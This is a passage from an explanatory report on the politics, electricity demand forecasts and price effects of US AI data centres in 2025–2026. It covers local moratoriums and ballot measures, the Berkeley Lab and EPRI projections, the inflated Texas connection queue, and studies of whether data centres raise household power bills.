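New York then became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). On 14 July Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more. She expects the pause to last about a year, while the state studies the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities, but the order has no fixed end date (Foley, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). The month before, legislators had passed a broader bill covering data centres of 20 megawatts and up, by 102 to 39 in the Assembly and 44 to 16 in the Senate, according to Newsday. Hochul had not signed it when she issued the order.

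Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, vetoed state regulations on data centres, and one of his deputies then urged Congress to pass them (Robinson, 2026, *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers*).

Cities and counties moved faster than states. Sanders's office counted more than 100 local moratoriums in March 2026, and by October the number had passed 300. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In California, local governments passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans between June and late October (Ortiz, 2026, *California cities pull the plug on data centers*). Data Center Watch, which tracks the political risks to data centres, reports that officials increasingly act before any developer has proposed a project (2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*).

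Levy (2026) reported in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that the opposition had changed the midterm campaign by late August. Bonatesta (2026) reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that on 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five full bans and 12 partial ones, and defeated 13 that would have helped or welcomed them. Some measures closely matched the critics' complaints. Grove City, Ohio, will require voters' approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry, Ohio, will require financial guarantees from hyperscale developers who seek certain tax incentives. Only in Harwood, North Dakota, did voters reject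 a limit, which would have required a review of data centres and some other developments.

These results exaggerate national opposition, because measures tend to reach the ballot where a project has already angered people. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, and nine of the 40 that favoured limits were non-binding. But the six local votes earlier in the year had also favoured limits, and officials took notice. Six days after the election, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5 to 0 to extend its moratorium to June 2027.

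So far the moratoriums have stopped little. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, checked projects one by one and found that only three, totalling about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in moratorium areas, were likely to be delayed. Its analysis left out the Texas pause. The firm expects 38 gigawatts to come online across the country in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most local bans do not affect the site, permit or timing of any real project. Bove gives a higher count, reporting that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 16 projects worth $64 billion. But a delayed project can still go ahead or move to the next county, so the number of disrupted projects is a poor measure of how much computing capacity the country loses.

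### Economists who doubt the growth

Economists who question the growth claims argue that the size of the spending is a poor measure of its value, since GDP counts a new data centre whether or not anyone uses it. They also point to imported hardware, the main reason Furman's estimate of the building boom's direct effect is so small. Acemoglu expects the gains from using AI to be modest too.

Servers also wear out or become obsolete quickly, which weakens the comparison with railways. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on servers that last five years. Its stock of machines grows for the first five years. After that, if prices and quality stay the same, the whole $10 billion goes on replacing old machines and the stock stops growing. GDP still counts the full amount of any domestic production involved, because it doesn't subtract depreciation.

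Sceptics also ask what else the money could have paid for. In a hypothetical case, $1 billion invested in data centres yields $80 million a year after depreciation, while the same sum in housing or factories yields $100 million. GDP might rise equally during construction, but choosing data centres would leave the country $20 million a year poorer. Investors normally seek the higher return, so sceptics must explain why they would choose the lower one. One possible reason is that tax exemptions make data centres look more profitable than they are. Another is that technology companies may overbuild because each fears falling behind its rivals.

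The argument is also weaker when electricians are out of work and credit is cheap, because data centres can then use idle resources without displacing much other activity. Weak productivity figures today also do not rule out the delayed gains that the Council of Economic Advisers expects. The sceptics' case therefore gives governments good reason not to count construction spending as lasting growth, but it is not an argument for banning construction that companies pay for themselves.

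### Build, but make data centres pay their own way

Some, including the IEA, take a position between the boosters and the supporters of a halt. They would let data centres go ahead if operators cover their own costs and disclose their demand. Disclosure matters because operators often request far larger connections than they use. This makes it hard for utilities to know how much to build, so they may end up with too much capacity or a shortage. If developers told planners how much power they expected to use and when, utilities could size new plants and lines more accurately. Good Jobs First also wants disclosure, though mainly of the tax saved on each building.

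Maine adopted this approach after the veto. Mills set up a 17-member advisory council that includes utility executives, an electricians' union official, a building contractor and a conservationist. She also told state agencies to protect customers from the cost of surplus power plants and of lines that a data centre might abandon. The aim is for data centres' costs to be "fully borne by the entities responsible", according to the Maine Department of Energy Resources' *Maine Data Center Advisory Council*. In December the council published a draft report calling for thorough protections, as Budion (2026) reports in *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections*. Shepherd's *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do* (2026) explains that the proposed rules would remove several incentives that developers often seek. The final report is due by 29 January 2027.

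Goetzel and colleagues want more than cost recovery. They argue that developers now compete so hard for sites with power and permits that communities can bargain for university access to computing, research partnerships and training. They also propose that developers and other investors put some of their shares in a fund for residents, which would pay out only if the project succeeded. Their main example is Wisconsin, where Microsoft is building data centres in Mount Pleasant. Microsoft has also helped to open a laboratory that brings AI to manufacturers and is working with a technical college to train more than 1,000 students over five years. However, it did not agree to these projects as part of a single bargain over the site, and most deals elsewhere still follow the old pattern. A small town can demand such terms only if it is willing to refuse the project, so the November votes may have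 improved the bargaining position of towns that want a better deal.

Working out how much a data centre should pay to cover its own costs is difficult. A utility can charge a developer for a substation that serves one building, but it cannot as easily charge for the higher wholesale price that everyone pays when a large new customer competes for the same power. Large-load tariffs and the Ratepayer Protection Pledge deal mainly with equipment and new power plants, so a data centre could meet all its contract terms and still raise other customers' bills.

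Supporters and critics part on five questions of fact:

- How much electricity will data centres use, and how much of the power that developers request will they never need?
- Do data centres raise other customers' bills, or do they lower them by sharing the fixed cost of the grid?
- Do the projects that came because of a tax exemption bring in more revenue than the state gives up on all of them?
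- How much does spending on AI add to GDP after subtracting imported equipment and the other investment it displaces?
- Has AI raised output per hour in the businesses that use it, or only the investment figures of the companies that build it?

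## How much electricity AI data centres use, and how far forecasts can be trusted

The world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption at AI-focused data centres grew about three times as fast. Data centres used about 1.7 per cent of the world's electricity, based on the total of 28,200 TWh in the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*.

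Data centres account for a much larger share of growth in electricity demand in some countries than in others. World demand rose by around 800 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, with data centres adding about 70 TWh and China accounting for 58 per cent of the rise across all uses. In the United States, data centres made up about half of the country's increase.

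Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres, excluding cryptocurrency mining, used 192 TWh in 2024, which was 4.7 per cent of national consumption and 14 per cent more than in 2023. They calculated this from the number of servers in service rather than from meter readings. The IEA uses a broadly similar method, so agreement between the two estimates is weaker confirmation than it seems. EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026) reports a Harvard-led estimate that 403 hyperscale sites used 82 TWh in the twelve months from May 2024. That is a little over two-fifths of the national estimate, which leaves the rest to colocation buildings and companies' own data centres.

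The national share is a poor guide to the strain on a particular grid. Hyperscale sites alone take 10 per cent or more of the electricity sold in at least four states, according to *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026). In Virginia, data centres of all kinds take about 25 per cent. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body, expects data centres to take 41 to 59 per cent there by 2030, and more than 20 per cent in seven other states, according to *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026).

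### The 7 per cent figure

Some press reports give a much higher national share. The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* attributes its 7% figure to the IEA's Global Energy Review. The Review's electricity chapter does not give that figure, and the IEA's other numbers make it very unlikely.

Berkeley Lab's figure of 4.7 per cent implies that the United States consumed about 4,100 TWh of electricity in 2024. If consumption grew by 2 per cent in 2025, a 7 per cent share for data centres would be about 290 TWh. That would be 60 per cent of the electricity used by all the world's data centres, but the Energy Institute, an industry body, puts the American share at nearly 40 per cent, according to McCarthy's *Data centers use more power in the US than in any*. American data centres would also have had to add more than 100 TWh to the IEA's 2024 figure of about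 185 TWh, in a year when data centres worldwide added 70 TWh.

Data centres probably used about 5 per cent of the country's electricity in 2025. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) puts their use at more than 200 TWh, or 4.8 per cent. Smith and colleagues project growth of 22 per cent in 2025, which would bring use to about 234 TWh, or 5.6 per cent. If use then grows by the 29 per cent they project for 2026, the share will pass 7 per cent this year, so the headline may have been about a year early.

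The percentages vary partly because analysts divide by different totals for national electricity consumption. The Harvard-led study's 1.8 per cent implies a total of about 4,500 TWh, some 10 per cent more than Berkeley Lab's figure does. With that larger total, the same 192 TWh would be a little over 4 per cent. Terawatt-hours are therefore safer to compare than percentages.

### From chips to terawatt-hours

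Forecasts for the rest of the decade depend mostly on how many AI chips companies will install. Smith and colleagues build their estimate up from the hardware in five steps:

1. **Shipments.** The market research firm IDC estimates that companies shipped just over 7 million accelerators in 2024 and will ship 19 million in 2030. About a quarter are custom chips that firms such as Google and Amazon design for their own use; the rest are GPUs. The model sorts the chips into servers that hold between two and eight each, which gives more than 1.5 million accelerated servers shipped to the United States in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2030.
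2. **Lifetime.** The number in service each year is last year's number, plus new shipments, minus the machines that have reached the end of their lives. AI servers last five years in the model. Nearly 19 million would be running in 2030, almost 40 per cent of all servers.
3. **Rated power.** Manufacturers publish the most that each component can draw, and the model adds these up for each kind of server. Nobody knows exactly what chips sold in 2029 will need, so it treats every future top-end GPU as equivalent to Nvidia's B300.
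4. **Average power.** The idle draw of 20 per cent of rating comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Training falls from about 35 per cent of AI servers' power in 2024 to 20 per cent in 2030. At 80 per cent utilisation for training and 20 per cent for the rest, the average AI server would then be about 32 per cent busy.
5. **Everything else.** The model adds storage and networking equipment, then multiplies the total by PUE. The national average falls from 1.45 in 2024 to 1.36 in 2030 as more computing moves into AI buildings.

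Written as one line, the calculation is

annual electricity = (servers × average power × 8,760 hours + storage and networking) × PUE,

with a separate server term for each type of machine. The result for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8 per cent of US electricity. AI servers account for 55 per cent of that, about 357 TWh. Spread over 19 million machines, this comes to about 2.1 kilowatts each, day and night. One AI server would use as much electricity in a year as 1.7 average American homes, before any cooling.

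Smith and colleagues then changed one group of assumptions at a time.

| Case for 2030 | What changes | TWh | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 649 | 11.8% |
| Fewer chips | 15% fewer GPUs and custom chips | 578 | 10.5% |
| More custom chips | 15% more custom chips | 664 | 12.1% |
| Shorter lives | AI servers last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 | 10.7% |
| Busier servers | Servers running finished models are 30% busy, and idle AI servers draw 30% of rating | 782 | 14.2% |
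| All low values together | – | 521 | 9.5% |
| All high values together | – | 843 | 15.3% |

The busier-servers case changes the result most and has the weakest evidence. If working servers draw their full rating, the average draw of a server running finished models rises from 36 to 51 per cent of that rating, so the same machine uses over 40 per cent more electricity. The 20 per cent utilisation figure comes from conversations with industry experts, who told the lab that its earlier assumption of 40 per cent was much too high. No measurements confirm either number. The experts disagreed about idle power. Some thought that companies keep their servers in a more active state so that they respond quickly, which could push idle draw to 50 per cent of the rating. A hardware architect at a chipmaker supported 20 per cent.

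The shorter-lives case lowers electricity use because the model holds server purchases constant. If companies instead replaced every server that failed early, shorter lives would save little electricity and cost the owners much more.

The range from 521 to 843 TWh has no probability attached. Smith and colleagues call it a stress test, since the assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. But the range is narrower than the real uncertainty. No case includes an idle draw of 50 per cent or GPU purchases above IDC's forecast, though some assume purchases below it. The model also does not allow for a technical breakthrough, a financial crash or a shortage of grid power.

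### Why the 2030 forecasts disagree

EPRI forecasts that data centres will use 9 to 17 per cent of US electricity by 2030, which is close to Berkeley Lab's 9.5 to 15.3 per cent, but EPRI started from announced buildings instead of chips. Its lowest scenario assumes that most projects under construction will be running by 2030, along with a quarter of those in advanced planning. The highest includes everything under construction or in advanced planning, plus 30 per cent of early-stage projects. The method depends on how many projects fail, which is hard to know in advance. Marshall cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that about a third of the data centres due to open in 2026 may be late or never built.

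EPRI's range is roughly 390 to 800 TWh. Berkeley Lab's highest case is more electricity than EPRI's but a smaller share of the total, because Berkeley Lab assumes a larger total. It uses a forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the grid, that implies about 5,500 TWh in 2030. On NERC's forecast, uses other than data centres would grow by 24 per cent in six years, after a decade and a half in which total demand hardly moved. The IEA expects far less growth, with total US demand rising by a little over 420 TWh between 2025 and 2030, about half of it from data centres. If other uses grew as slowly as the IEA expects, Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh would be 13 to 14 per cent of the total instead of 11.8.

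The disagreement with the IEA over data centres themselves is larger. Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption* reports that in 2025 the IEA projected US data centres would use about 425 TWh in 2030. Berkeley Lab's reference case is 224 TWh higher, a difference greater than the total used by all US data centres in 2024. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to different assumptions about server and chip shipments, and their data are newer than the IEA's.

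The IEA revisited its world projection in 2026 and left it almost unchanged, at 950 TWh in 2030. That is hard to reconcile with Berkeley Lab's forecast for the United States. The IEA expects world use to rise by 465 TWh between 2025 and 2030. On Berkeley Lab's path, the United States alone would add about 415 TWh. That would leave about 50 TWh of growth for the rest of the world, including China, which the IEA expects to be one of the two main sources of growth.

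Some of Berkeley Lab's choices probably make its reference case too high. IDC counts every custom chip in the world as if it were in the United States, although Google rents out its own chips from data centres in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Hong Kong, and the lab had no data to correct this. The IEA expects high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027, and it thinks such bottlenecks have made the most aggressive forecasts for the next few years less likely. After 2030 it sees more chance of higher-than-expected demand, because factories and grids will have had time to expand.

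### From energy to connections

Power companies cannot tell from annual energy use alone how large a connection to build. Dividing 649 TWh by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of 74 GW. If data centres use half of their connection capacity on average, as Berkeley Lab assumes, they would need 148 GW of capacity in 2030, up from about 44 GW in 2024, an average of 17.4 GW more each year.

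The 148 GW requirement depends heavily on the 50 per cent figure. At 40 per cent it would be 185 GW, and at 60 per cent 123 GW, with no change in the electricity used. In the busier-servers case, data centres use 782 TWh, an average of 89 GW, but the machines and buildings are the same as in the reference case. The connections would still total 148 GW, and data centres would use 60 per cent of that capacity on average. A forecast of annual energy can thus be wrong by a fifth while the forecast of connections is right.

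Some of the 148 GW may never use the public grid. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of gas generators built at data centres could be supplying them by 2030, mostly in the United States. Developers build their own generators to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but a site needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than its demand to guarantee supply when a generator fails or the load jumps. Gas turbines are also in short supply. Only about a fifth of these projects had begun clearing land or building when the IEA checked satellite images.

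SemiAnalysis forecasts that 38 GW will come online in 2027 alone, more than twice Berkeley Lab's yearly average. SemiAnalysis counted projects, while Berkeley Lab converted its figure from electricity use, so the two may not measure quite the same thing. Even so, a gap this large shows that forecasters disagree widely about next year, let alone 2030.

### Why connection queues overstate demand

A developer who wants power applies to the local utility or grid operator, which studies whether the grid can meet the extra demand and what new infrastructure it would need. Applications waiting for an answer make up the connection queue, and the one in Texas is especially striking.

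*Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reports that large customers with 438 GW of demand were waiting in June 2026 to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state. Almost 90 per cent of that demand, about 390 GW, was from data centres. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) put the total at 474 GW by early August. The record peak demand of all Texas customers combined is 91 GW. The data centres in the June queue alone came to more than two and a half times the connections that Berkeley Lab's reference case implies for the whole country in 2030, and about four times the roughly 100 GW of data centres that developers actually plan in Texas, by a count that Crosier and colleagues quote.

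Requests for grid connections exceed real demand for three reasons. Developers file duplicate requests with several utilities because they do not know which will connect them first. Landowners and speculators file requests with no customer in mind, since a place in the queue can make a site easier to sell. Developers who do build request more power than they will use.

Suppose a company wants one campus and asks three utilities for 500 megawatts each, adding 1,500 megawatts to their queues. It builds one campus, withdraws the other two applications, and draws 250 megawatts on average. The queued total was six times its average use, even though the company would have been willing to build at any of the three sites. Planners cannot simply divide every queue by six, because lines must carry a site's peak demand, not its average, and nobody outside the company knows which site it will choose.

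Texas has started to sort the projects in its grid connection queue. In June regulators approved a new process that studies projects in groups, the first of which is called Batch Zero. According to Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, Governor Abbott ordered an audit in August of every data centre in the queue, and developers who fail to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community may lose access to the grid. Disclosing owners would show when one company is behind several applications. ERCOT delayed its Batch Zero review during the audit.

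Inflated requests have also distorted official forecasts. The forecasts ERCOT published in 2026 implied that Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production within six years, but ERCOT says they are wrong because of the influx of data centres, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close* (2026). In a lower ERCOT projection, cited by Crosier and colleagues, peak demand reaches 175 GW by 2032, nearly double the record. In 2025 ERCOT had expected 33 GW of new demand from AI and cryptocurrency sites by 2031.

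Even an accurate queue would be hard to turn into a forecast, because a few giant projects dominate it. Most Texas campuses are smaller than half a gigawatt, but a handful are several times that size. Crosier and colleagues fitted a statistical curve to the sizes and assumed that about 26 new data centres arrive each year at random times. These average 0.225 GW each, which gives 6 GW a year. But sizes vary so much that one year's additions have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 8 GW, which is larger than the average. The total therefore depends more on whether one or two of the biggest campuses go ahead than on dozens of ordinary ones.

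PJM raised its forecast of demand for the year starting in mid-2028 by about 2 GW, largely because of data centres. Its July 2026 auction for that year then attracted only about 525 MW of new supply. The 2 GW is small beside the Texas figures, though they aren't directly comparable because it is a revision to one year's forecast and the Texas figures describe a queue. But PJM's forecast determines how much power-plant capacity customers must pay for, whether or not the data centres open on time.

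### Why energy per query falls while the total rises

Better software and chips have recently cut the energy AI uses for a given task at least tenfold each year, according to the IEA. A simple text question now typically takes less electricity than running a television for the same length of time. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search in the world, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now.

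Total electricity use depends on how many tasks people run, what kind they are and how much energy each one takes. Video generation, long chains of reasoning and agents that carry out many steps on their own can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. In a hypothetical case, people run 100 simple tasks that use one unit of energy each, or 100 units in total. A year later, the energy per simple task has fallen to a tenth of a unit and people run 300 tasks. If all 300 are simple, the total drops to 30 units. But if three of them are agent tasks that each need 500 times as much energy as a simple one, those three use 150 units and the total rises to about 180.

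The main model providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold in the year before the IEA's 2026 study. Lower costs probably explain part of that growth, as Jevons described for coal, though better models would have attracted users anyway. The IEA points out that no comprehensive statistics exist on how often or how intensively people use AI. This is why forecasters count chips instead of queries.

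Counting chips also helps explain why more efficient software may not reduce electricity use. While companies are short of computing power, software that halves the energy needed to answer a question lets the same servers answer twice as many questions with about the same electricity. Use falls only if companies buy fewer servers or leave them idle for longer. More efficient hardware would also take time to have an effect. Thomas Wilson of EPRI told Marshall that a much more efficient server would have to scale up very rapidly to make much difference to demand before 2028.

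### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2016 Berkeley Lab estimated that US data centres had used about 70 TWh in 2014 and expected them to use about 73 TWh in 2020. This forecast made sense at the time because companies were moving their computing from small, half-idle server rooms to large buildings that wasted far less power, and the savings had been offsetting most of the growth. But use had already reached 76 TWh by 2018, according to Crosier and colleagues. The lab has since revised its 2014 figure down to 58 TWh, so use grew by about 31 per cent in four years, whereas the 2016 report had expected 4 per cent in six. The forecasters could hardly have foreseen AI servers, which barely existed even in 2018, but they had also assumed that a one-off gain from moving to better buildings would continue.

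The lab's next forecast, in December 2024, gave a wide range instead, from 6.7 to 12 per cent of US electricity by 2028. Its latest estimate for 2028 is 464 TWh, in the middle of that range. The two forecasts agree about 2028, but the only full year that Smith and colleagues could check was 2024, when use was at the low end of the range. Fewer GPUs had shipped in 2023 and 2024 than the earlier data showed, and servers running finished models appear to be idle more of the time. The latest forecast therefore starts lower than the older one and rises more steeply to reach the same level by 2028.

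Forecasts of chip shipments have been even less stable. IDC revises its figures about every six months, and has recently cut its estimates for 2030 by as much as half. It now expects companies to buy fewer, larger and more powerful chips, and part of the cut comes from a change in what it counts as one chip. During 2025, IDC also raised its forecasts of revenue from these chips. If a company buys half as many accelerators and each draws twice the power, its electricity use does not change, so Berkeley Lab's energy forecast did not halve along with the chip estimates.

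Other forecasters have mostly revised their estimates upwards. EPRI's latest estimates are about 60 per cent higher than those from two years earlier, because companies had announced many more and larger projects. The IEA has a better short-run record. The 17 per cent growth in 2025 was in line with its projection, and its world figure for 2030 has barely changed.

This pattern fits how the industry buys equipment. Companies order chips six months to two years ahead, so a forecast for next year rests largely on orders already placed. For later years, analysts are estimating prices, designs and demand for products that do not exist yet.

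The 2026 figures will provide the first useful test of Berkeley Lab's steeper path, on which data centres' electricity use would grow by 29 per cent that year, adding about 68 TWh. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that total US consumption will rise by close to 2 per cent in 2026, or roughly 83 TWh, driven by air conditioning and industry as well as data centres. If those other uses add as much as they did in 2025, total demand would have to grow by about 2.6 per cent for Berkeley Lab's path to hold.

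## Whether data centres raise other customers' electricity bills

Data centres' growing electricity use could raise or lower other customers' bills, depending on what the extra power costs to supply and how regulators divide that cost.

### Why new demand can push prices either way

A power system that sells 100 TWh a year for $10 billion charges an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If data centres buy another 10 TWh, which takes $0.5 billion a year in fuel and other running costs to supply, the new average price depends on how much the system must also spend each year on new plants and wires.

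| New plants and wires | Total cost | Sales | Average price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.5 billion | 110 TWh | 9.5 cents |
| $0.5 billion a year | $11.0 billion | 110 TWh | 10.0 cents |
| $1.5 billion a year | $12.0 billion | 110 TWh | 10.9 cents |

If the data centres need no new equipment, they share the existing fixed costs and the average price falls. If new equipment costs $0.5 billion a year, the price stays the same, because the data centres add $1 billion to total costs and, at the old price, $1 billion to revenue. If the equipment costs more than that, the price rises. EPRI's general rule is that prices fall when new customers cost less to serve than the average customer does today.

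Wholesale markets complicate the calculation because every plant running at a given moment receives the price of the most expensive one. Suppose the extra demand raises that price by 0.6 cents per kWh and utilities buy all their power on the market. Existing customers then pay $0.6 billion more for the same 100 TWh, and the average price reaches 10.1 cents before anyone has built a plant or a line. This extra money goes to the owners of plants that would have run anyway and whose costs have not changed. A utility that owns its plants and charges customers what those plants cost largely avoids this increase.

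High prices should lead companies to build new power plants, which bring prices down again after a few years. Watten and colleagues therefore expect lasting growth in demand to lower average prices wherever companies can build freely. They acknowledge that companies currently cannot build freely, because gas turbine makers have long backlogs, transformers are scarce, tariffs have raised the price of solar panels, and the federal government has stalled approvals for wind and solar projects.

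### Wholesale prices have risen

*Processing Power*, a Dallas Fed working paper by Owen Kay, Robert Reaser and Reid Taylor, gives the most detailed national estimate. Its October 2026 revision estimates that data centres had raised wholesale electricity prices by 6.9 per cent nationally and by 15.0 per cent in northern Virginia by 2025.

Nobody can observe what prices would have been without data centres, so the three economists simulated them:

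1. They estimated what it costs each coal, gas and oil unit in the country to produce one more megawatt-hour. This is the fuel it burns times the price of fuel, plus maintenance and pollution permits.
2. For every hour, the model runs the cheapest units until they cover the demand that wind, solar, nuclear and hydroelectric plants leave over. The cost of the last unit is the price.
3. They removed the data centres' demand and ran the model again. The difference in price is the data centres' effect.

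The effect on prices varies greatly from hour to hour because some plants cost far more to run than others. In 2025 the average coal unit cost about $31 per megawatt-hour to run, the average gas unit $47 and the average oil unit $356. Extra demand may hardly change the price on a mild night, but on a hot afternoon it may force operators to start an oil unit.

Earlier drafts of *Processing Power* gave different estimates. The March 2026 version put the national effect so far at 2 to 6 per cent, and another put it at 3 to 5 per cent. For 2028, the March version forecast an increase of 20 per cent if companies built moderately and 50 per cent if they built every proposed data centre and ran them at high utilisation. The October version's preferred forecast is 12.3 per cent.

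The main design change is that the March model kept power flows between regions fixed, while the October model lets 23 regional markets trade over lines of limited capacity, so a region short of power can import it from one with idle plants. Trade probably explains much of the fall in the 2028 forecast, and it also means data centres raise prices in regions that host few of them. But the 2025 estimate rose, so both figures are sensitive to modelling choices.

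The data on data centres are also incomplete. About a third of the centres in the March version had no published power capacity, so the economists filled in the missing figures. None had published how much of their capacity they used, so the economists tested several assumptions about it. They also left out strategic bidding by power companies and the cost of starting up plants.

Roughly half of the extra money that customers paid generators went to plants that would have run without the higher price.

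Household bills rise by less than wholesale prices, because wholesale energy is only part of the bill. If it makes up 40 per cent, a 6.9 per cent rise in wholesale prices adds about 2.8 per cent to the bill, before counting any saving from sharing fixed costs. The San Francisco Fed's *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* (2026) estimates that data centres would raise annual inflation in 2030 by 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points. Slower growth in wind and solar could nearly double that effect. The effect on overall inflation is small because electricity is a small part of what households buy.

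Two studies of particular places also found increases. Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California compared prices before and after data centres opened with prices in similar places. Hiatt and Mark Mills summarised the results in *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from the National Center for Energy Analytics, an energy think tank. At individual points on California's grid, the charge for congested lines rose by $2.30 per megawatt-hour in the year after a first data centre opened, and by $1.45 on average across all openings. In 55 price zones elsewhere, the total price rose by $3.44, mainly because operators had to run costlier plants.

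Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons?*, looked instead at the periods when companies were training and releasing large AI models. Wholesale prices rose by up to 25 per cent in the most affected PJM zone, which is a peak figure, not an average. Companies seldom disclose when or where they train a model, so the team relied mostly on release dates.

### Retail rates have moved much less

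Watten and colleagues reach the opposite result for households, estimating that 10 per cent more data-centre capacity in a state cut residential rates by about 0.4 per cent between 2015 and 2024. They also calculate that data-centre growth between 2019 and 2024 cut the average household's rate by 6 per cent, but they base that figure on the estimate for 2015 to 2024. Their separate estimate for 2019 to 2024 is half as large, which would make the cut about 3 per cent.

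The result depends heavily on the instrument, the length of highway planned in each state in 1947. Comparing states without it gives an effect close to zero. The instrument also scores low on the standard test of instrument strength. Because a state's 1947 mileage never changes, the calculation cannot control for all of the state's permanent characteristics, and instead compares states within 16 regions. If states with long planned highways also have cheap power for some other lasting reason, such as nearby gas fields, the method wrongly attributes the low prices to data centres.

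Their uncertainty range still excludes an increase. If their estimate is read as the effect of doubling capacity, the range is a fall of 1.4 to 12.1 per cent. They also examined the accounts of large investor-owned utilities that sell 69 per cent of US retail electricity. As the theory predicts, costs for both wires and power plants rose by a smaller percentage than sales. Within a state, higher sales to businesses went with slightly lower prices for households. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that big customers share fixed costs.

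EPRI, where two of the three researchers work, is part of the power industry, and utilities benefit from selling more electricity. That is a reason to check the work closely, but not to dismiss it. NCEA also takes a position. It blames higher rates partly on wind and solar power replacing plants that can run on demand, and it subtitled its brief "Don't Blame the Data Centers".

Ryu and Hiatt found that between 2015 and 2025, doubling a utility's data-centre capacity was associated with residential retail prices 0.62 per cent higher, or less than $1 a month for a typical household. The increase appeared mainly among customers of electric cooperatives and city-owned utilities. NCEA found no statistically significant effect for investor-owned utilities, which serve 68 per cent of customers. Fast-growing areas may attract data centres and have rising rates for unrelated reasons, so even this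 small estimate may be too high.

The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) at Rutgers University estimated how data centres affect the monthly electricity bills of nearby households. One estimate was an increase of about $0.35 and another was a decrease of about $2.00, but either could be due to chance. The lab also found no sign of an increase in other ZIP codes served by the same utility.

County studies find higher prices, but the findings are fragile. Yue and Zeng estimate that retail prices rise by about 5 per cent after a data centre opens, where the local utility's territory is small enough for them to isolate the effect. They stress that the figure isn't universal. The consultancy E3 criticises the estimate in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), noting that the result for the full sample is noisy and that the median facility had a capacity of only 10 megawatts,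 about 1.2 per cent of its utility's annual load. A customer that small could hardly raise prices by 5 per cent at a large utility, but it might at a small one, which is where the increase appears.

Alvarez and colleagues found that electricity prices rose more between 1995 and 2020 in counties where data centres grew faster. Their coefficient is 0.009 for each 2.7-fold increase in a county's cumulative data-centre revenue, which probably means 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. They label it a percentage change, which would make it 0.9 per cent. But the national price rose by nearly 4 cents over those 25 years, or more than half, so the average price change of 0.038 they report appears to be in dollars. The coefficient fell to 0.001 and lost statistical significance when they compared counties only with others in the same state.

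A revised version by Alvarez and colleagues uses a new instrument based on terrain that made fibre routes cheap and on access points to the fibre network. It finds that electricity prices do rise, but only some time after data centres arrive.

Bills also rose for reasons unrelated to data centres. In California, where rates have risen 64 per cent since 2019, wildfire costs account for about 40 per cent of the increase, according to Rhodium Group, a research firm. Customers in New England and New York paid for storm damage, higher gas prices and renewable-energy rules. Watten and colleagues calculate that average US rates rose 5.2 per cent a year from 2021 to 2024, while core consumer prices rose 5.8 per cent.

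### Why the studies disagree

Most of the disagreement arises because the studies look at different prices in different years. *Processing Power* simulates the cost of generating power, but not the cost of the wires that deliver it. Watten and colleagues measure the whole household rate, which includes both. A rise in wholesale prices is therefore compatible with a fall in retail rates.

The period studied matters because the United States had spare capacity for most of the 2010s, after a long period of flat demand. A data centre that opened in 2017 often used plants and lines that were partly idle, while one that opened in 2025 was more likely to need new ones. Most of the evidence on retail prices ends in 2024, before the sharpest price increases in PJM reached customers. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages could reverse their result.

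Every study that compares places can miss price rises that those places share. If data centres in Virginia raised the price of power by the same amount across all the states in PJM, a New Jersey town with a data centre and one without would both pay more, so a comparison between them would find no effect. The same thing happens if data centres push up the national price of natural gas. Watten and colleagues leave that effect out and expect it to have been small, since data centres accounted indirectly for only about 2 per cent of US gas use in 2024. Comparisons between nearby places are better at detecting local costs, such as a new substation, than the shared costs of a wholesale market.

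E3 notes that states with growing demand have often had falling rates, and that Berkeley Lab found the same pattern except in PJM.

### PJM, where supply ran short

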